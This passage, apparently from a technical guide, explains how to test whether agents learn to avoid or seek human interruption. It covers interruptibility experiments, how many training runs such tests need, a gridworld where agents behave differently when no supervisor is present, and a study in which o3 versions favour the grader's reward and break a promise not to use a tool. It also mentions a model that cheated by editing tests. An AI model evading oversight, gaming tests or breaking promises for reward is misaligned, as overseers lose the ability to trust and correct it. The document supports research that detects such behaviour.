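Möhn's revised version, in *Questions on the (Non-)Interruptibility of Sarsa(λ) and Q-learning*, used ten times as much data. Each combination of algorithm and environment had at least 156 training rounds, each starting from scratch and lasting 200 episodes of at most 500 steps. Möhn also made the agents break ties at random, because always choosing the same action in a tie had made the carts move asymmetrically.

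| Algorithm | Mean position, uninterrupted | Mean position, interrupted | Standard deviation, uninterrupted | Standard deviation, interrupted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sarsa(λ) | −0.056 | −0.116 | 0.450 | 0.374 |
| Q-learning | −0.074 | −0.160 | 0.485 | 0.394 |

Both averages moved left, as avoidance would predict. But Möhn drew almost no conclusions from them and ended with a list of questions.

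Each stop ended the episode with a reward of 0, so the agent lost the reward it could have earned by balancing for longer. If an algorithm treats the stop as a true end to the episode, keeping left is the correct response for both Sarsa(λ) and Q-learning. The experiment therefore doesn't test the guarantee for Q-learning, which applies when an overseer temporarily replaces the agent's actions. Möhn suggested trying that kind of interruption next.

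Other settings could also have produced a leak. Möhn set λ to 0.9, high enough for uncorrected returns to carry the effect of a stop back to earlier moves. The agents estimated values using the same weights for all positions, so a change near the boundary could affect values elsewhere. Q-learning moved further left than Sarsa(λ), but it also had a discount factor of 0.999 instead of 0.99, so the difference is weak evidence about the algorithms.

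Cutting the data off at the boundary makes the size of the shift hard to interpret. If an uninterrupted cart crosses at step 50, Möhn's analysis drops the rest of the episode, while a cart that stays left contributes all 500 steps. The averages in both groups are therefore biased to the left. This wouldn't create a difference between agents that behave identically, but once their behaviour differs, the two averages cover different portions of that behaviour.

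The last difficulty is ruling out chance. The standard deviations describe how positions varied over all time steps, but testing the shift requires knowing how much the average position varied from one training round to the next. If almost all the variation was between rounds, the shift for Q-learning would be about 1.7 standard errors, which chance could explain. If most of it was the cart moving around within each round, the same shift would be strong evidence. Möhn noticed that the distribution of Q-learning's positions stayed stable for six million steps, which is at least 60 rounds, and then began to change, so differences between rounds may well have been large.

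Comparing separate averages for each round would settle this point. Stopping the cart at 1.0 units to the left instead would be a useful further check. Cart-pole is symmetric, so real avoidance should then push the cart to the right by the same amount.

### How many training runs a test needs

The sample size in these tests is the number of independent training runs. Ten thousand test episodes with one trained agent measure that agent's preference precisely, but they don't show whether the same training would produce that preference again.

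*Deep Reinforcement Learning that Matters* (2017) reports training one algorithm ten times, changing only the random seed. When the researchers split the runs into two groups of five, the groups' learning curves differed significantly (p = 0.0016). A comparison of five interrupted agents with five uninterrupted ones could likewise suggest that interruptions changed the agents' preferences when the difference came only from the seeds.

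Suppose each run ends with an agent that either avoids the overseer or doesn't. If the true rates in the two groups are p₁ and p₂, with an average of p̄, the number of runs needed per group is about

n = [1.96√(2p̄(1 − p̄)) + 0.84√(p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂))]² / (p₁ − p₂)²

The 1.96 sets the chance of a false alarm at 5%, counting differences in either direction, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real difference. For rates of 50% and 70%, the result is 3.72/0.04, or 93 runs per group. The number falls to 20 per group for rates of 50% and 90%, and rises to 388 for 50% and 60%. With ten runs per group, a test would miss the difference between 50% and 70% most of the time.

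Finding no cases also doesn't prove that the true rate is zero. If 3% of training runs produce an agent that presses the off switch, about one in twenty sets of 100 runs will still include no such agent. Zero cases in 100 runs, as in Frye and Feige's off-switch test, is therefore compatible with a true rate of nearly 3%, and zero cases in 15 runs is compatible with a rate of 18%.

*How Many Random Seeds?* (Colas, Sigaud and Oudeyer, 2018) explains how to choose the number of runs for two common statistical tests, and warns that the error rates can be wrong if the data don't fit a test's assumptions. *Empirical Design in Reinforcement Learning* (Patterson, Neumann and colleagues, 2023) notes that the growing scale of experiments often conflicts with the need for statistical evidence. This conflict is a serious obstacle on real robots, where a single run can take hours. A developer can run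 the full comparison in a small simulation first. Comparing action probabilities instead of yes-or-no outcomes also usually takes fewer runs.

The number of test cases also matters. In *What Broke & Why*, a practical book on training language models, Verma (2026) reports that the ranking of results changed when an evaluation grew from 36 samples to 500.

### When the agent can see whether anyone is watching

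Testing without the overseer can miss a leak if the agent behaves differently when it detects supervision. Leike and colleagues built a gridworld to study this problem, which they compared to diesel cars behaving differently during emissions tests. The rewards for reaching the goal and for each step are the same as in their off-switch world, but the short path crosses a yellow tile, where the agent loses 30 points only if a supervisor is present. The supervisor is present in a random half of the episodes, and the agent can see whether the supervisor is there.

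The designers want the agent to take the long path every time, so they score it with a hidden performance function that always penalizes stepping on the tile, even when the agent's own reward doesn't. Both of their agents, A2C and Rainbow, learned to take the short path when the supervisor was absent. This was the best policy for the reward they received, so a fault in the reward explains the result without assuming a hidden motive.

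The design is a good template because it randomises the supervisor's presence, makes that presence visible to the agent, and scores the agent on something it doesn't observe. In the corridor, a lamp at S could show whether the overseer is on duty. Suppose the stops are instructive because the corridor is unsafe. An agent that learned the corridor is unsafe takes the detour whether the lamp is on or off. An agent that learned only about the overseer values "short" at 4.5 with the lamp on and 9 with it off, so it takes the detour only when the lamp is on. If the stops are neutral, the agent should take the short route in both cases, and any difference is a leak.

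In the original experiment, Leike and colleagues trained with 20 random seeds and discarded the worst quarter of the runs, mainly because A2C was unstable. Discarding runs isn't suitable in a test for leaks, because the discarded runs could be the ones in which an agent learned to avoid the overseer. Leike and colleagues caution that even with all the runs included, such tests can reveal a problem but cannot prove there isn't one.

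### Whom a trained language model is serving

A language model may recognise a test like this one and adjust its behaviour. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, developed a method that changes the model's beliefs without changing the test. They wanted to know whether a model does what its developers and users want or what it thinks will earn reward from its grader, the automated process that scores its work. In ordinary training the two usually agree, so the model's behaviour looks the same either way.

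The longer account of the study, *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026), describes the procedure in detail. The researchers generated thousands of documents, such as news articles and company memos, written as though some invented fact were true. They trained one copy of a model on documents in which the grader prefers one coding style and users prefer the opposite. A second copy got the reverse. If R is how often a copy uses style f, the measure is

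R(grader wants f, users don't) − R(users want f, grader doesn't)

A positive gap means that the model follows the grader's preference over the users'. The two preferences have to conflict, because a model taught only the grader's preference might infer that users share it and adopt the style to please them.

Højmark and colleagues first checked the method on three models, each of which they had trained to please users, the grader or OpenAI's leadership. On short Python tasks, it identified the right party for all three. On three other sets of tasks, the model trained to please users leaned slightly towards the grader on average, possibly because its training had been the least successful. They also tested a model that had learned to cheat by editing the tests when Redwood Research trained it on coding tasks. Its average gap in favour of the grader was 86 percentage points, compared with 33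 for the original model.

They then applied the method to four saved versions of OpenAI's o3 from a single training run that focused on capabilities and included no safety training. Averaged over 14 sets of coding tasks, the gap in favour of the grader grew during training. Gaps between other parties, such as users and OpenAI's leadership, changed less. That counts against the idea that later versions simply absorbed the documents better, since better absorption should have widened those gaps too. The growth was clear on some sets but uncertain on others.

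In another test, the model promised a supervisor not to use a certain tool, then needed that tool to finish its task. One copy of the model had learned that the grader rewards finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership wants honesty, and the other had learned the reverse.

| Version of o3 | Broke the promise when the grader rewarded finishing | Broke the promise when the grader rewarded honesty | Gap |
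|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The late version had broken its promise at a similarly high rate before it read any of the documents, so the large gap comes mainly from the copy that expected a reward for honesty and became much more honest. This honesty is worrying because it could disappear if the model's beliefs about the grader changed.

The evidence comes from one training run and mostly from short tasks. A small gap would also be hard to interpret, because it could mean either that the model doesn't care about the grader or that it didn't recall the documents. Højmark and colleagues had to adjust the documents and training repeatedly before the method worked reliably.

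They studied beliefs about a grader, but a developer could adapt the design to study beliefs about a person with a stop button. One copy of a coding agent would learn that overseers stop agents for running the full set of tests, while the developer wants the tests run. The other would learn that overseers stop agents for skipping the tests, while the developer wants the tests skipped. If the second copy runs the tests more often than the first, avoiding stops matters more to the agent than the developer's wishes. Repeating this on matched models trained with and without stops would show whether the stops had caused that preference.

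### From symptom to setting

Each check in this table changes the suspected setting and then repeats the comparison between matched agents with the overseer absent.

| Symptom | Likely setting | Check that would confirm it |
|---|---|---|
| The action the overseer blocks has lost value in the state where the block happens | The log stores proposed actions | Log executed actions; the value should recover |
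| The blocked action keeps its value, but the choice leading there has lost value | Sarsa's target, or a multi-step return that includes the stop | Set n to 1 or λ to 0; if the loss remains, use the agent's own next action in the target |
| The agent tries to get stopped in a task that costs points per step | Stops marked as true endings | Mark them as truncations; the attraction should disappear |
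| One-step Q-learning leaks despite a correct log | A network that shares parameters between states | Reweight the records to their uninterrupted proportions, or train a table on the same task |
| A policy-gradient agent still avoids the overseer after a change to λ alone | A critic trained on interrupted returns | Correct the critic and end the advantage sum at the control boundary together |
| Actions that nobody interrupted become more or less likely after a batch with many stops | Advantages rescaled with the human's steps included | Remove those steps before computing the mean and standard deviation |
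| The agent heads for places where a human takes over | A rescue or bonus credited to the steps before it | Cut credit at the control boundary, or set the bonus to zero and keep the takeovers |
| The overseer never has to step in, but the task remains undone | A penalty on interventions with too little task reward | Remove the penalty and mark stops as truncations; success should rise |
| The agent follows the lesson only when it can see the overseer | A penalty that applies only under supervision | Apply the same penalty in unsupervised episodes; the difference should disappear |
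| A language model drops a sound habit that was common in stopped attempts | One score for every token, with neutral stops counted as failures | Remove neutral stops before computing the group's mean |
| Most trained agents are fine, but the ones the developer keeps avoid the overseer | Selection by total reward | Rank the agents again on episodes without an overseer |
| Instructive stops change nothing | Executed-action logging, truncation or cut traces | Let the instructive stops count as true endings, and keep the credit that leads back from them |
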